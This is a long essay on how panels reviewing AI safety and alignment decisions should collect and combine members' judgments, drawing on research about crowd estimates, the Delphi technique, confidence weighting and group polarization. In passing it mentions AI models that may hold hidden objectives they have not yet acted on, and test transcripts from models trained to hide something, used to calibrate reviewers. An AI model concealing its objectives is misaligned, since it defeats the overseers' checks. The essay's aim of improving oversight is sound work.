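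A more serious limit is that the audience in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions. Almost everyone knows something that helps them estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, if only how tall an ordinary building is, and nobody in the audience had a stake in the answer. Reviewers of an alignment proposal may all lack the relevant knowledge, and they may have colleagues to please or a product to release.

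Discussion in small groups has also improved forecasts. In a 2022 experiment, untrained people made more accurate predictions after they had discussed a question and agreed on an answer, and the average of the agreed predictions from as few as two groups beat the average of 100 individual ones. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites evidence that discussion also helps teams of expert forecasters. These findings are a reason not to rule out discussion for forecasts about AI, even though nobody on the panel can demonstrate the answer. They support having several groups forecast separately more than having everyone argue toward a consensus in one meeting.

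### Talking before anyone has an answer

In all the experiments just described, people answered alone before they interacted. Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, also tested pairs who didn't. For quantities that could take a wide range of values, pairs who made separate estimates and then talked were more accurate than the average of those estimates, because talking helped them catch enormous errors. For quantities with natural limits, such as percentages, they were about as accurate as the average. But when pairs talked without first making separate estimates, discussion greatly harmed their accuracy on both kinds of question, and they considered a narrower range of possible answers.

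Writing down a verdict before discussion might entrench it, because people who already have a preference give more credit to facts that support it, as Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found with job candidates. But reviewers form opinions as they read, whether or not anyone asks for them, and for numerical estimates at least, skipping the written answer seems to be worse. A sensible compromise is to keep the written answers hidden until the group has pooled its facts. Nobody then has a public position to defend while sharing facts, although people may still be privately attached to their answers.

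### The Delphi technique

The Delphi technique turns these precautions into a set procedure. Participants answer separately, and a coordinator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers, often with the reasons they gave. The coordinator repeats the process until the answers settle or it seems time to stop. This keeps anyone from monopolising the discussion, and participants don't need to know which answer came from the head of the department.

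The evidence that Delphi improves accuracy is mixed. *Improving deliberation* describes a comparison by Sniezek in which groups forecast sales. Every technique that let members interact, including Delphi, did slightly better than averaging their separate forecasts, but Delphi wasn't the best of them. Becker and colleagues treat their exchange of numbers as a computerised Delphi. This exchange brought the group mean closer to the truth in 61% of trials in earlier experiments, but in only 45% in their own. Its advantage over open discussion was that the result depended less on which side of the mean most people started on.

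Coordinators also have to decide how much to reveal. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that people's estimates improved by similar amounts whether they saw everyone's answers or only the average. In Zurich, however, when students saw only the average, their estimates shifted so that the truth lay further from the centre of the range.

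A group can't solve a hidden profile by sharing numbers alone. The two reviewers who each knew half of what was wrong with the hacking test wouldn't have found the problem by exchanging probabilities. A Delphi exercise on a safety question should therefore circulate facts and reasons as well as estimates.

### Thinking it over with an AI system first

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of using AI to prepare people for a discussion. The participants were 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a neutral summary of a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and gave an initial opinion. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask what they thought, what they actually knew, and how someone who disagreed might reason. Others answered similar questions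 in writing without a chatbot, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Each group of three then discussed the policy by text.

Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher on an index of discussion quality based on justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and trying to find common ground. About 62% of them scored above the median control group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. Writing without the chatbot did not detectably improve discussion quality, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

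The trial measured the quality of the discourse. The policy questions had no ground truth, so there is no way to tell whether anyone's judgment improved. The language model that served as the chatbot also did the scoring. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and with human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement. But people who have just spent seven minutes with the model may pick up habits that it scores highly.

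For anyone collecting independent judgments, when people changed their opinions matters more than the discourse scores. During the reflection stage, 30% of the people who used the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved about equally far and in the same direction in every condition, so there is no sign that the chatbot steered people, though a less neutral one might. If ten reviewers consult the same assistant before they write down their verdicts, those verdicts are no longer independent, even if the reviewers never speak to each other.

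### What to record, when, and from whom

The procedure below draws on these experiments, most of which used trivia, so it is worth trying first on questions with known answers.

1. Get an answer from everyone who could influence the outcome, including the chair and any senior person who plans only to listen. If the panel consists of models, run each in a separate conversation so that it can't read the others' verdicts. If a judge is about to read a debate, ask the judge too.

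2. Collect the answers after people have read the evidence and before any discussion, including email threads and conversations with a shared AI assistant.

3. Ask for a number where possible, such as the probability that the model would pass a stricter version of the test, together with how confident the person is. Then ask for the main reasons, and for any relevant fact that the others may not know. People should give the number first, since writing out a case for an opinion can make it more extreme.

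4. Have someone outside the panel keep the answers. Circulate the facts first and let people discuss them. Then reveal all the estimates at once, without names.

5. If there are enough people, split them into groups that don't talk to each other. This also splits up what they know, so every group should get the full list of facts from everyone, but not the other groups' conclusions.

6. After the discussion, ask each person to answer again in private, even if the group has agreed on an answer. In Buenos Aires, the average of these private answers was somewhat more accurate overall than the average of the group answers, though it depended on the question. If possible, have a few people answer twice without any discussion, as a control.

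For wide-ranging quantities, the panel should use the median of the private answers, with each group contributing the same number of people, and keep the initial answers alongside it. If everyone moved towards the first speaker and the notes contain no new fact or argument to explain the shift, the panel has probably had a cascade, and its initial answers are the better guide. If an assessment reports a unanimous panel but has no initial answers on file, readers can't rule out that most of the panel was copying, so they shouldn't count its members as independent votes.

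## Weighing people who are confident, talkative or quick to answer

Giving every panel member one vote makes sense if the members are about equally reliable. In a discussion, though, some members gain more influence than others, whether or not anyone intends it. People usually can't tell who is right, so they go by how sure the others sound, how much they talk and how soon they answer. Confidence seems the most useful of these cues, and experiments have shown fairly precisely when it helps.

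### Two people and a faint target

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two displays of six striped patches, for 85 milliseconds each. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained the odd patch, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. From many such trials, the experimenters calculated sensitivity for each person and for the pair's joint answers. Sensitivity measures how steeply accuracy rises as the odd patch gets easier to see.

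In the first experiment, the partners were fairly evenly matched, and the pairs were more sensitive than their better member, which is rare for groups. Bahrami and colleagues explained the result with a model in which partners tell each other only how sure they are and then go with whoever is surer.

The pair's sensitivity follows in a few steps. Suppose the difference in contrast is $C$, and each person perceives it with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. We can then write sensitivity as $s = 1/\sigma$. A person's confidence depends on how large the difference looks compared with that error, so it averages $Cs$ and has a random error of size 1. Going with the surer partner is the same as adding the two confidences, with a plus sign for one display and a minus sign for the other, and seeing which way the total points. The total averages $C(s_1 + s_2)$, and two independent errors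 of size 1 combine into one of size $\sqrt{2}$. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The pair beats its better member only if the weaker member has more than $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41%, of the better member's sensitivity.

Take a contrast at which the stronger partner is right 84% of the time when working alone.

| | Weaker partner has 80% of the stronger's sensitivity | Weaker partner has 20% of the stronger's sensitivity |
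|---|---|---|
| Stronger partner alone | 84% right | 84% right |
| Weaker partner alone | 79% right | 58% right |
| Pair's sensitivity, if the stronger partner's is 1 | 1.8/√2 = 1.27 | 1.2/√2 = 0.85 |
| Pair | 90% right | 80% right |

In the right-hand column, the stronger partner would do better working alone. The weaker partner still feels sure fairly often, mostly because of random error, and the pair gives that feeling as much weight as the stronger partner's confidence. If the partners could share exactly what they saw and how reliable their eyesight was, the pair's sensitivity would be $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$. That is never lower than the stronger partner's sensitivity, so even a very weak partner would help a little.

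To test this, Bahrami and colleagues secretly made the displays harder to read for one partner. These unequal pairs did no better than their stronger member, and most of those below the 40% mark did worse. The partners didn't know about the interference, so they had no particular reason to discount either person's judgment.

Two more experiments separated talking from feedback. In one, partners learned the right answer after every trial but could state only their choices, and the pairs didn't beat their better member. In the other, partners could talk but never learned the right answers, and the pairs did beat their better member. This is encouraging for questions about AI, which often have no available answer. But talking helps only if the partners are similar in ability, which is hard to tell without known answers.

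If the formula carried over to two reviewers deciding whether an argument is sound, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would need a partner who is right at least 70% of the time. Nobody has shown that it carries over. Reviewers can also give reasons, and a good reason can show that a hesitant reviewer is right.

### When confidence follows the crowd

The pairs may have gained little from conversation beyond learning who was surer. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, got the same benefit without any interaction by pairing people's answers afterwards and taking the more confident person's answer on each trial.

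Koriat also found that, on questions most people get wrong, taking the more confident answer did worse than relying on the better individual. People's confidence reflects how widely others share their answer more than whether it is correct. The two usually go together because most people are usually right. The researchers who know an alignment question best may have learned the same mistaken assumption from the same papers. In that case, the most confident of them would be no safer to follow than the rest.

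Some people are also habitually more confident than others. Koriat (2015) reports that once researchers adjust for these differences, the more confident people on a given question are more likely to be right. A chair can roughly make this adjustment by asking whether a reviewer is more confident than usual for that reviewer. Certainty from someone who is usually hesitant may deserve more weight than certainty from someone who is often certain.

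### Treating unequal partners as equals

When one partner is much better than the other, the pair should favour the better partner's opinion, but people do this far too little. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) put 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China in pairs and gave each pair 256 trials of a similar visual task. When partners disagreed, a randomly chosen partner made the final decision. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), the better partner was right about 70% of the time in disagreements but gave way more than 40% of the time. The weaker partner was right about 30% of the time and gave way only about half the time.

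By the report's benchmark, the better partner should have given way in 30% of disagreements. That is correct for someone who can tell which 30% they are wrong about. Someone who can't tell should never give way, because they would then be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if they gave way at random in 30% of cases. So the benchmark may understate the mistake.

Equality bias, the tendency to treat unequal partners as equals, didn't differ significantly between the three countries. It persisted when the experimenters showed both men how well each was doing, secretly widened the gap in ability, or paid for correct answers. Bahrami, the senior researcher, suggested that people may want to share responsibility for errors or avoid shutting a partner out. Either motive could easily affect a panel of colleagues.

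Recording private answers first, as the previous section recommended, may make this bias worse. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues (2016) compared pairs who decided privately and then discussed their disagreements with pairs who negotiated an answer immediately. When partners differed in reliability, the less reliable one had too much influence in pairs that decided privately first, whereas the more reliable one dominated, as they should, in pairs that negotiated immediately. Perhaps people who have already announced an answer feel entitled to have it count.

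The case for private answers still holds, but this is another reason to keep them sealed until the panel has exchanged facts. In the experiment by Hertz and colleagues, the partners knew they had disagreed before they began to talk.

### Whether the right people are sure

In a larger group, what matters is whether the members who know more are also surer than the rest. Goedde-Menke, Diecidue and colleagues (2022), in *Getting more wisdom out of the crowd*, illustrate this with a question about the percentage of German electricity demand that fossil fuels met in 2021. They put the true answer at 60%. Imagine two groups that make the same six guesses but rate their own competence differently:

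| Guess | Self-rating in group A | Self-rating in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 6 |
| 32% | 3 | 4 |
| 35% | 2 | 5 |
| 48% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 65% | 7 | 3 |

The plain average is about 42% in both groups. If each guess is weighted in proportion to its author's self-rating, group A's average rises to 49%, which is closer to the truth, and group B's falls to 36%. The two groups know the same amount, but the members who know more rate themselves higher only in group A.

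In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) tested whether this predicts the effect of a real discussion. They studied 969 face-to-face discussions in which 211 teams estimated distances, historical dates, stock prices and other quantities. Each person gave an estimate and a confidence rating, talked with the others for a few minutes, and then estimated again without having to agree. The study compared these second estimates with the average of the team's initial estimates.

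Discussion sometimes beat that average and sometimes did worse. It was more likely to help when the team was collectively calibrated, meaning that its more accurate members were also its more confident ones. Silver and colleagues explain that groups tend to listen to their most confident member. Silver told Knowledge at Wharton that calibration predicted the benefit beyond what the team's prior knowledge predicted. Discussion was also more likely to help when people could identify the most knowledgeable member.

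The teams were poor judges of whether talking had helped. They became more confident about 90% of the time but more accurate only about 55% to 60% of the time. They expected discussion to improve their answers and afterwards said it had. A panel's sense that it now understands a problem better is therefore weak evidence that it does. A panel also cannot measure its collective calibration on the question in front of it, because that requires knowing the correct answer.

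Groups may be able to improve their calibration in advance. In *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* (*Management Science*), Goedde-Menke and colleagues had 288 students in Münster, in groups of twelve, estimate percentages and rate their own competence on each question. Before any discussion, weighting the estimates by these self-ratings gave 1% more error than a plain average. After two rounds of discussing unrelated questions, it gave 6% less error, and after four rounds, 26% less. They conclude that the weighted estimates then matched or beat a prediction market, in which people bet on the answer.

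One explanation is that people learn from others' reactions whether their opinion of themselves is justified. Another is that having to defend an estimate makes them think about how they reached it. The evidence after four rounds is thin, though, with only 16 cases. Two of these counted as well calibrated and none as badly calibrated, while 2 of the 64 cases measured before any discussion counted as well calibrated and 9 as badly calibrated. Still, a practice discussion takes little effort, and a panel about to review a safety argument could hold one on an old argument whose flaws are already public.

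### How people gain influence without knowing more

People also gain influence in group discussions by seeming competent. In *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, Anderson and Kilduff (2009) attribute much of assertive people's influence to behavior that makes them seem competent. According to Anderson's figures, quoted in Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, people in the top quarter for dominance gave answers 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the bottom quarter, although the two groups were equally competent.

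Overconfident people may sincerely believe in their own ability. In three later studies of pairs and groups, Anderson found that people who overrated their ability gained higher status because their peers came to see them as more competent. Cheng, Anderson and Tenney (2021), in *The social transmission of overconfidence*, propose that people also adjust their opinion of themselves to the confidence that others in their group display. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that partners' confidence ratings drift towards each other over repeated trials. Members' stated confidence may therefore be a worse guide to who knows what at the end of a long meeting than at the start.

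People who talk more are more likely to be seen as leaders. Some researchers have argued that only the amount of talk matters, not its quality, which is known as the babble hypothesis. *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) found that speaking time predicted who emerged as leader even after controlling for intelligence, personality and gender. Silicon Canals reports that Loignon and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 among 38 teams on a simulated climb of Mount Everest.

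That doesn't prove that groups ignore what people say. A group may ask someone it already respects more questions, which would make that person talk more. MacLaren told PsyPost that speaking time might stand in for something else, such as interruptions or posture, or that researchers may not yet have a good way to measure content. These studies also measured who looked like a leader, not whose answer the group adopted or whether it was right.

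The opening minutes seem to matter most. In *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams*, the people whom others picked as leaders had spoken more in the first fifth of the session but didn't dominate the rest of it. A person's share of the talking in that first fifth accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often others picked them.

A quick answer can be a sign of bias. Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024) show this mathematically in *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*, for a large group of people who gather evidence separately until they are convinced. Someone who starts out nearly convinced needs very little evidence, so in a large enough group the first people to decide are those with the strongest initial leanings, and they decide in line with those leanings whatever the truth is. The last to decide choose as if they had started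 out neutral. In a real panel, a quick answer might also come from an expert who has seen the problem before. But if a chair asks "any objections?" and treats the first reply as the group's view, that reply may well come from someone who had made up their mind before seeing the evidence.

### When listeners punish false confidence

Listeners can correct for overconfidence when they catch it. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which people judged witnesses who differed in confidence. In the one The Psychologist describes, the witnesses testified about a car accident, and the confident witness at first seemed more credible. After people learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

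Although the mistake was unrelated to the accident, people apparently took it as evidence about how much each witness's confidence was worth. In related experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which of two opposing witnesses people believed. They argue that people trust confidence when they have no other information, and switch to judging a speaker's calibration when they can. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults judge calibration but five- and six-year-olds don't, so it is probably a skill people acquire.

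How much trust people lose in an overconfident speaker depends on how the speaker conveyed confidence. Tenney, Meikle and Hunsaker (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared verbal and nonverbal expressions of confidence. Meikle, quoted by the Mendoza College of Business, says that overconfident candidates who expressed their confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted even after people learned that it was unjustified. One likely reason is that a firm voice and a straight back, unlike the statement "I'm 95% sure", are not claims that can turn out to be false.

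Listeners can correct for a speaker's false confidence only if, before they next rely on that person, they find out that the speaker was wrong and remember how sure the speaker had been. Forecasters of world events get this kind of feedback. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* describes a three-year tournament in which thousands of people predicted hundreds of events. On average they were overconfident by only about 3%, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1%.

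Alignment questions rarely supply such feedback. Suppose a reviewer says very confidently that a model has no hidden objective. If the model then behaves well for a year, the reviewer may have been right, or the model may have a hidden objective that it has not yet had a reason to act on. Reviewers may not even know how good they are at this kind of judgment, since people may not know their actual competence on a new task, as Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017) point out in *When Confidence and Competence Collide*.

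Feedback isn't always enough either. The men in the equality-bias experiment kept deferring to weaker partners even when they could see the scores. In other experiments on pairs, Minson (2011) found that telling people how accurate they had been didn't make them more willing to listen to a partner or more accurate. The people who judged the witnesses did better, perhaps because they were outsiders who didn't have to tell a partner that his opinion counted for less. If so, someone outside the panel should set the members' weights.

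### Choices for a panel

Written rounds remove the influence of voice, posture and speaking time, but polished prose can still sway people, and an AI participant can produce it on any subject. They also remove some useful signals, such as a hesitant tone that can warn others a speaker is guessing. Participants have to convey that uncertainty through the probability they give with each written answer. Mellers suggests asking everyone to think of at least one reason they might be wrong, which has reduced overconfidence among professionals in several fields.

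If the panel meets in person, the chair can give everyone the same amount of time and start with those who usually say least. This should at least stop a talkative member from taking over in the first few minutes. None of these experiments shows that equal speaking time makes a group more accurate, and it could worsen equality bias if people take equal time to mean equal expertise. Spending some of the time on questions helps. When Minson had partners ask each other what their estimates were based on, they moved further toward each other's estimates and became more accurate than when they explained their own.

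The best substitute for missing feedback is a set of test questions with known answers. For a panel on AI safety, these could include code with planted bugs, or transcripts from models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide something. Each reviewer gives an answer and a probability that it is right. The score is the squared difference between that probability and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong, so lower averages are better. Someone who always says 90% and is right on six questions out of ten averages 0.33. Someone who always says 60% and is right equally often averages 0.24. Even someone who knows nothing and always says 50% would average 0.25, which is better than the overconfident reviewer. Reviewers get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, so exaggerating can't improve it.

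Twenty questions are usually enough to identify a reviewer who claims to be 90% sure but is right 60% of the time, but too few to reliably distinguish a reviewer who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time. Some of the questions should be ones that most people get wrong, because confidence is most misleading on those. The test also has to resemble the real task, because someone who knows how good they are at finding bugs may not know how good they are at spotting deception. If no suitable test exists, the panel should give everyone equal weight rather than rely on self-ratings. Among the students in Münster, self-ratings did slightly worse than a plain average until the students had practised together.

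## Preventing a group from talking itself into a more extreme view

A panel can weight its members sensibly and still leave a discussion with a stronger version of the opinion it started with. Psychologists call this group polarization. In everyday speech, "polarization" usually means two camps moving apart. Group polarization can cause this if each camp talks only to itself, but it can also happen in a single group with no opposing camp.

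### From the "risky shift" to de Gaulle

James Stoner came across the effect in 1961, in a master's thesis at MIT. He gave management students dilemmas in which someone had to choose between a safe option and a more attractive but riskier one. In one, an engineer with a secure job could join a new company that might fail. The students stated the lowest chance of success at which they would advise taking the risk, then discussed each dilemma in groups until they agreed. The groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone, despite the reputation committees have for caution. When Wallach, Kogan and Bem repeated the experiment in 1962, the average shift toward risk was a little under one chance in ten per dilemma.

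Researchers have since run more than 300 studies of the effect, according to *Group Influence*, a textbook chapter by one of the early investigators. They first called it the "risky shift", but on some dilemmas, such as whether a couple who had been quarrelling should marry, groups were regularly more cautious than their members. Groups seemed to exaggerate their members' existing leanings.

Moscovici and Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the effect isn't limited to risk. They had French students rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, discuss them in groups of four until they agreed, and then rate them again alone. Brauer et al. (1995) recount that the students started out favourable to de Gaulle and unfavourable to Americans, and that discussion strengthened both attitudes. The shifts were a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale. According to EBSCO, Moscovici and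 Zavalloni thought polarization was likely when a topic means something to the people discussing it, and less likely with tasks like comparing the lengths of lines. People who work on AI safety usually care a good deal about the questions they review, so their discussions may be prone to polarization.

### Arguments or comparison

Two explanations for why groups become more extreme have competed since the 1970s. According to persuasive-arguments theory, people shift because of the reasons they hear. When a group leans towards a view, its members usually know more arguments for it than against it, but each member knows only some of them. Discussion therefore gives everyone new arguments that mostly support that view.

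According to social comparison theory, people shift because they learn where others stand. Most people like to think they are at least as bold, tolerant or careful as their peers. Someone who discovers that the others hold the admired view just as strongly may take a more extreme position to stay ahead of them.

Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that comparing themselves with others motivates group members to shift toward a more extreme view, and that arguments make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replied that arguments alone are an adequate explanation. The dispute is hard to settle because someone who learns a colleague's position may start thinking of reasons for it. Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of 21 articles found that both processes contribute, with an average correlation of about 0.75 for arguments and 0.44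 for comparison. Those figures come from experiments designed to bring out one process or the other, so they don't show how much each contributes in an ordinary meeting.

Brauer et al. found that people's attitudes also become more extreme when they state them repeatedly, and a long discussion gives them many chances to do so.

The remedy for a panel depends on what causes the shift. If arguments cause it, the panel needs to hear the arguments it is missing. If members shift because they compare positions, they need to discuss the evidence without learning one another's positions.

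### When a more extreme view is the right one

Suppose there are six arguments that a safety test is sound and three that it isn't. Each of three reviewers knows two arguments in favour and one against, and no two reviewers know the same ones, so each starts with a balance of +1. After they share their arguments, each knows all nine and has a balance of +3. All three now hold a more extreme view, although nobody reasoned badly.

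Suppose the reviewers would be undecided without any arguments, and each argument independently doubles the odds in its own direction. One reviewer's arguments then give odds of $2^2/2^1$, or 2 to 1, that the test is sound, which is a probability of 67%. All nine arguments together give $2^6/2^3$, or 8 to 1, which is 89%. A group that stayed at 67% after hearing all nine would be ignoring evidence.

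But the group could also reach 89% without justification. There might be three more objections that none of the reviewers has heard, perhaps because they all trained in the same place. Or the reviewers might all have started with the same three arguments and counted each other's repetition of them as new evidence.

| | All the arguments there are | What they justify | Where the group ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
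| Reviewers pool different arguments, and nothing is missing | 6 for, 3 against | 89% | 89% |
| Reviewers pool different arguments, but have never heard three of the objections | 6 for, 6 against | 50% | 89% |
| Reviewers all know the same arguments and count repetitions as new | 2 for, 1 against | 67% | 89% |

An observer who sees three reasonable reviewers become more confident during a meeting can't tell whether they should have without the reasons each wrote down beforehand. If the lists are nearly identical and nobody raised anything new, the increase in confidence isn't justified. If the lists differ, combining the reasons could justify it, provided the group isn't missing a set of objections.

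The best way to check whether a group has missed any objections is to give the same evidence to someone with a different background, who hasn't heard the group's conclusion, and ask for objections. A record of the meeting can't show what was missed, because it doesn't include arguments nobody thought of. The overlap between the group's list and the outsider's gives a rough idea of how many objections are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many bugs an inspection missed. Suppose the group found three objections and the outsider found four, including two of the group's three. The outsider seems to find about two-thirds of all the objections, so if four is two-thirds of the total, there are about six. The two lists contain five different objections, so there is probably at least one more to find.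 With numbers this small the estimate is crude, and it will be too low if the outsider tends to miss the same objections as the group.

Another clue, from *Beyond Polarization* (2026), is whether members' opinions change order. Suppose three reviewers rate a proposal 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. If they finish at 7, 8 and 9, they have become more extreme but kept their order. If the reviewer who began at 6 finishes at 9, that person has probably reconsidered. In the study, opinion change was related to selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments. But an unchanged order isn't proof of a bad discussion, since in the example with nine arguments everyone learns the same amount and the order stays the same.

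### Like-minded citizens and angry juries

The best-known demonstration outside the laboratory took place in Colorado in 2005. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 citizens from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in groups from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They spent about fifteen minutes on each issue trying to reach a group decision, and gave their own opinions anonymously before and after.

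The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. On an international treaty to limit global warming, people in Colorado Springs started out close to neutral and ended up opposed. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. Since the final answers were anonymous, people weren't just going along with others in public.

These questions depend partly on values, so this doesn't prove that anyone's judgment got worse. Still, a lack of opposing arguments seems a likely cause of the groups' move toward more extreme views. A group in Boulder probably had nobody who could make a good case against the treaty, and a group in Colorado Springs may have had nobody to make the case for it. Sunstein (2009) adds that a group cut off from outsiders can come to distrust what they say, which leaves nothing to interrupt its move toward the extreme.

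In juries, the direction of a shift can depend on the form of the answer. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in all, that considered cases in which a company had injured someone. Jurors recorded their own judgments first and then agreed on a verdict. When they used a scale with fixed ends to rate how severely the company should be punished, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as the earlier research would predict.

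When the juries set punitive damages in dollars, the jury's award was typically higher than its median member's figure before deliberation, and in 27% of juries it was at least as high as the highest figure any member had proposed. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry": arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. For example, a juror can easily argue that a large company won't notice a small fine, but it's harder to find an equally persuasive reply. Deliberation among the six jurors also made the dollar awards more erratic.

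A review board could face a similar asymmetry, favoring either caution or release. It may be hard to argue against "better safe than sorry" in a safety team, or against "we can always patch it later" in a company with a release date.

### Deliberative Polls

The main evidence against a general law of polarization comes from Deliberative Polls, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and assign people at random to small groups. Participants get a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and advisers with opposing views check it beforehand. Trained moderators make sure the groups cover the arguments on each side, and never hint at their own views. The groups also question panels of experts who disagree. They don't vote or seek consensus, and at the end everyone answers the survey again confidentially.

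*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 poll that brought 526 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend to discuss 47 proposals. Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of them. By the end, the parties' average positions had moved closer on 22 of those 26. For example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Opinions hardly changed in a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions without taking part.

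People who started at 0 or 10 on the eleven-point scale moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Someone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inward, but the changes were still significant compared with the control group. Participants also warmed to the other party, with Democrats' average rating of Republicans rising from 19 to 33 on a 100-point scale and Republicans' rating of Democrats rising by about as much. Some of the effects later faded.

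These results don't contradict the Colorado experiment as directly as they seem to, because Fishkin and colleagues measured the gap between two parties, while the psychologists measured how far a group moves as a whole. Both parties can move in the same direction, and then the gap can narrow while the group becomes more extreme. This happened with a proposal to give every newborn child a government savings bond:

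| Average support, from 0 to 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Republicans | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Gap between the parties | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Average of the two parties | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The gap between the two parties nearly halved, so the proposal is a case of depolarization. But their average fell from just below the midpoint of 5 to well below it, which is group polarization in Stoner's sense. The participants may well have been right to turn against the idea after thinking about its cost. A 1970s study, *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, found the same combination in experiments with 455 students. When groups contained two opposed camps, the camps moved much closer together, while the group as a whole showed a smaller version of the usual shift.

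Results from 21 Deliberative Polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, allow a more direct test. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, the group's average moved towards the nearer extreme only 45% of the time, and the typical change was a very slight move towards the middle. Chance would produce some movement towards the middle, because a group that looks extreme in one survey does so partly because of random variation. Opinions within groups became more alike in about 60% of cases, but not by much. Individuals did change their views, moving by a fifth of the scale on average.

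So discussion doesn't inevitably polarize a group, but it's less clear whether the absence of polarization is a sign of good reasoning. If people start out indifferent because they know little about an issue, learning more could reasonably make their views stronger. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, object to treating moderation as desirable and polarization as suspicious. In their experiment on immigration, the people who became more extreme had much the same social backgrounds, thinking styles and emotional profiles as those who became more moderate.

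### Which part of the format does the work

Deliberative Polls differ from the Colorado discussions in several ways, including that they use mixed groups, provide briefings and moderators, and don't ask the group to reach a decision. Any of these could explain the different results, and researchers disagree about which matter most.

Good evidence supports mixing people with different opinions. The two camps of students converged in an ordinary experiment, without a weekend of briefings and expert panels. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts this, because each camp supplies arguments the other lacks, while a simple version of social comparison theory predicts that the camps will move apart. The students also converged less on more popular topics, presumably because they had already heard most of the arguments. *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization* (2021) estimated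 how a group's make-up changed its members' views, using the random assignment of people to discussion groups at a large event on US fiscal policy. It found patterns of persuasion that didn't fit the supposed law of polarization.

But groups don't seem to need a mix of views to avoid becoming more extreme. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) sorted Finns by their attitudes to immigration and put some in like-minded groups and others in groups with four people from each side. All the groups followed deliberative norms and procedures. People who opposed immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to one another, and participants learned about as much in both kinds of group.

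*Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* describes an experiment on whether deliberative norms can keep like-minded groups from becoming more extreme. In a related publication, *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues conclude that discussion rules with a moderator do counteract polarization in such groups. The evidence on rules comes largely from a small circle of researchers in Finland, so it would be good to see the studies repeated elsewhere.

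Like-minded groups sometimes moderate for other reasons. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, a 2026 preprint, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local organization for refugees. Their groups were either like-minded or mixed, and decided either by unanimous agreement or by the median of their members' choices. Deliberation consistently moved the groups towards a fair division. Perhaps even like-minded people had fairness arguments for a middle position, but a question about whether a model is safe has no such natural compromise.

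A briefing alone is probably not enough. Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier polls tested parts of the format separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. The format also bans votes and shows of hands, and it doesn't ask groups for a collective decision. Both rules have a sound rationale, but nobody has isolated the effect of either in these polls. Banning votes should limit social comparison, which depends on people knowing where others stand. A group that must reach a consensus will end up more uniform, and pressure to agree could also push it towards the side that was ahead at the start.

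### A review board whose members have a lot in common

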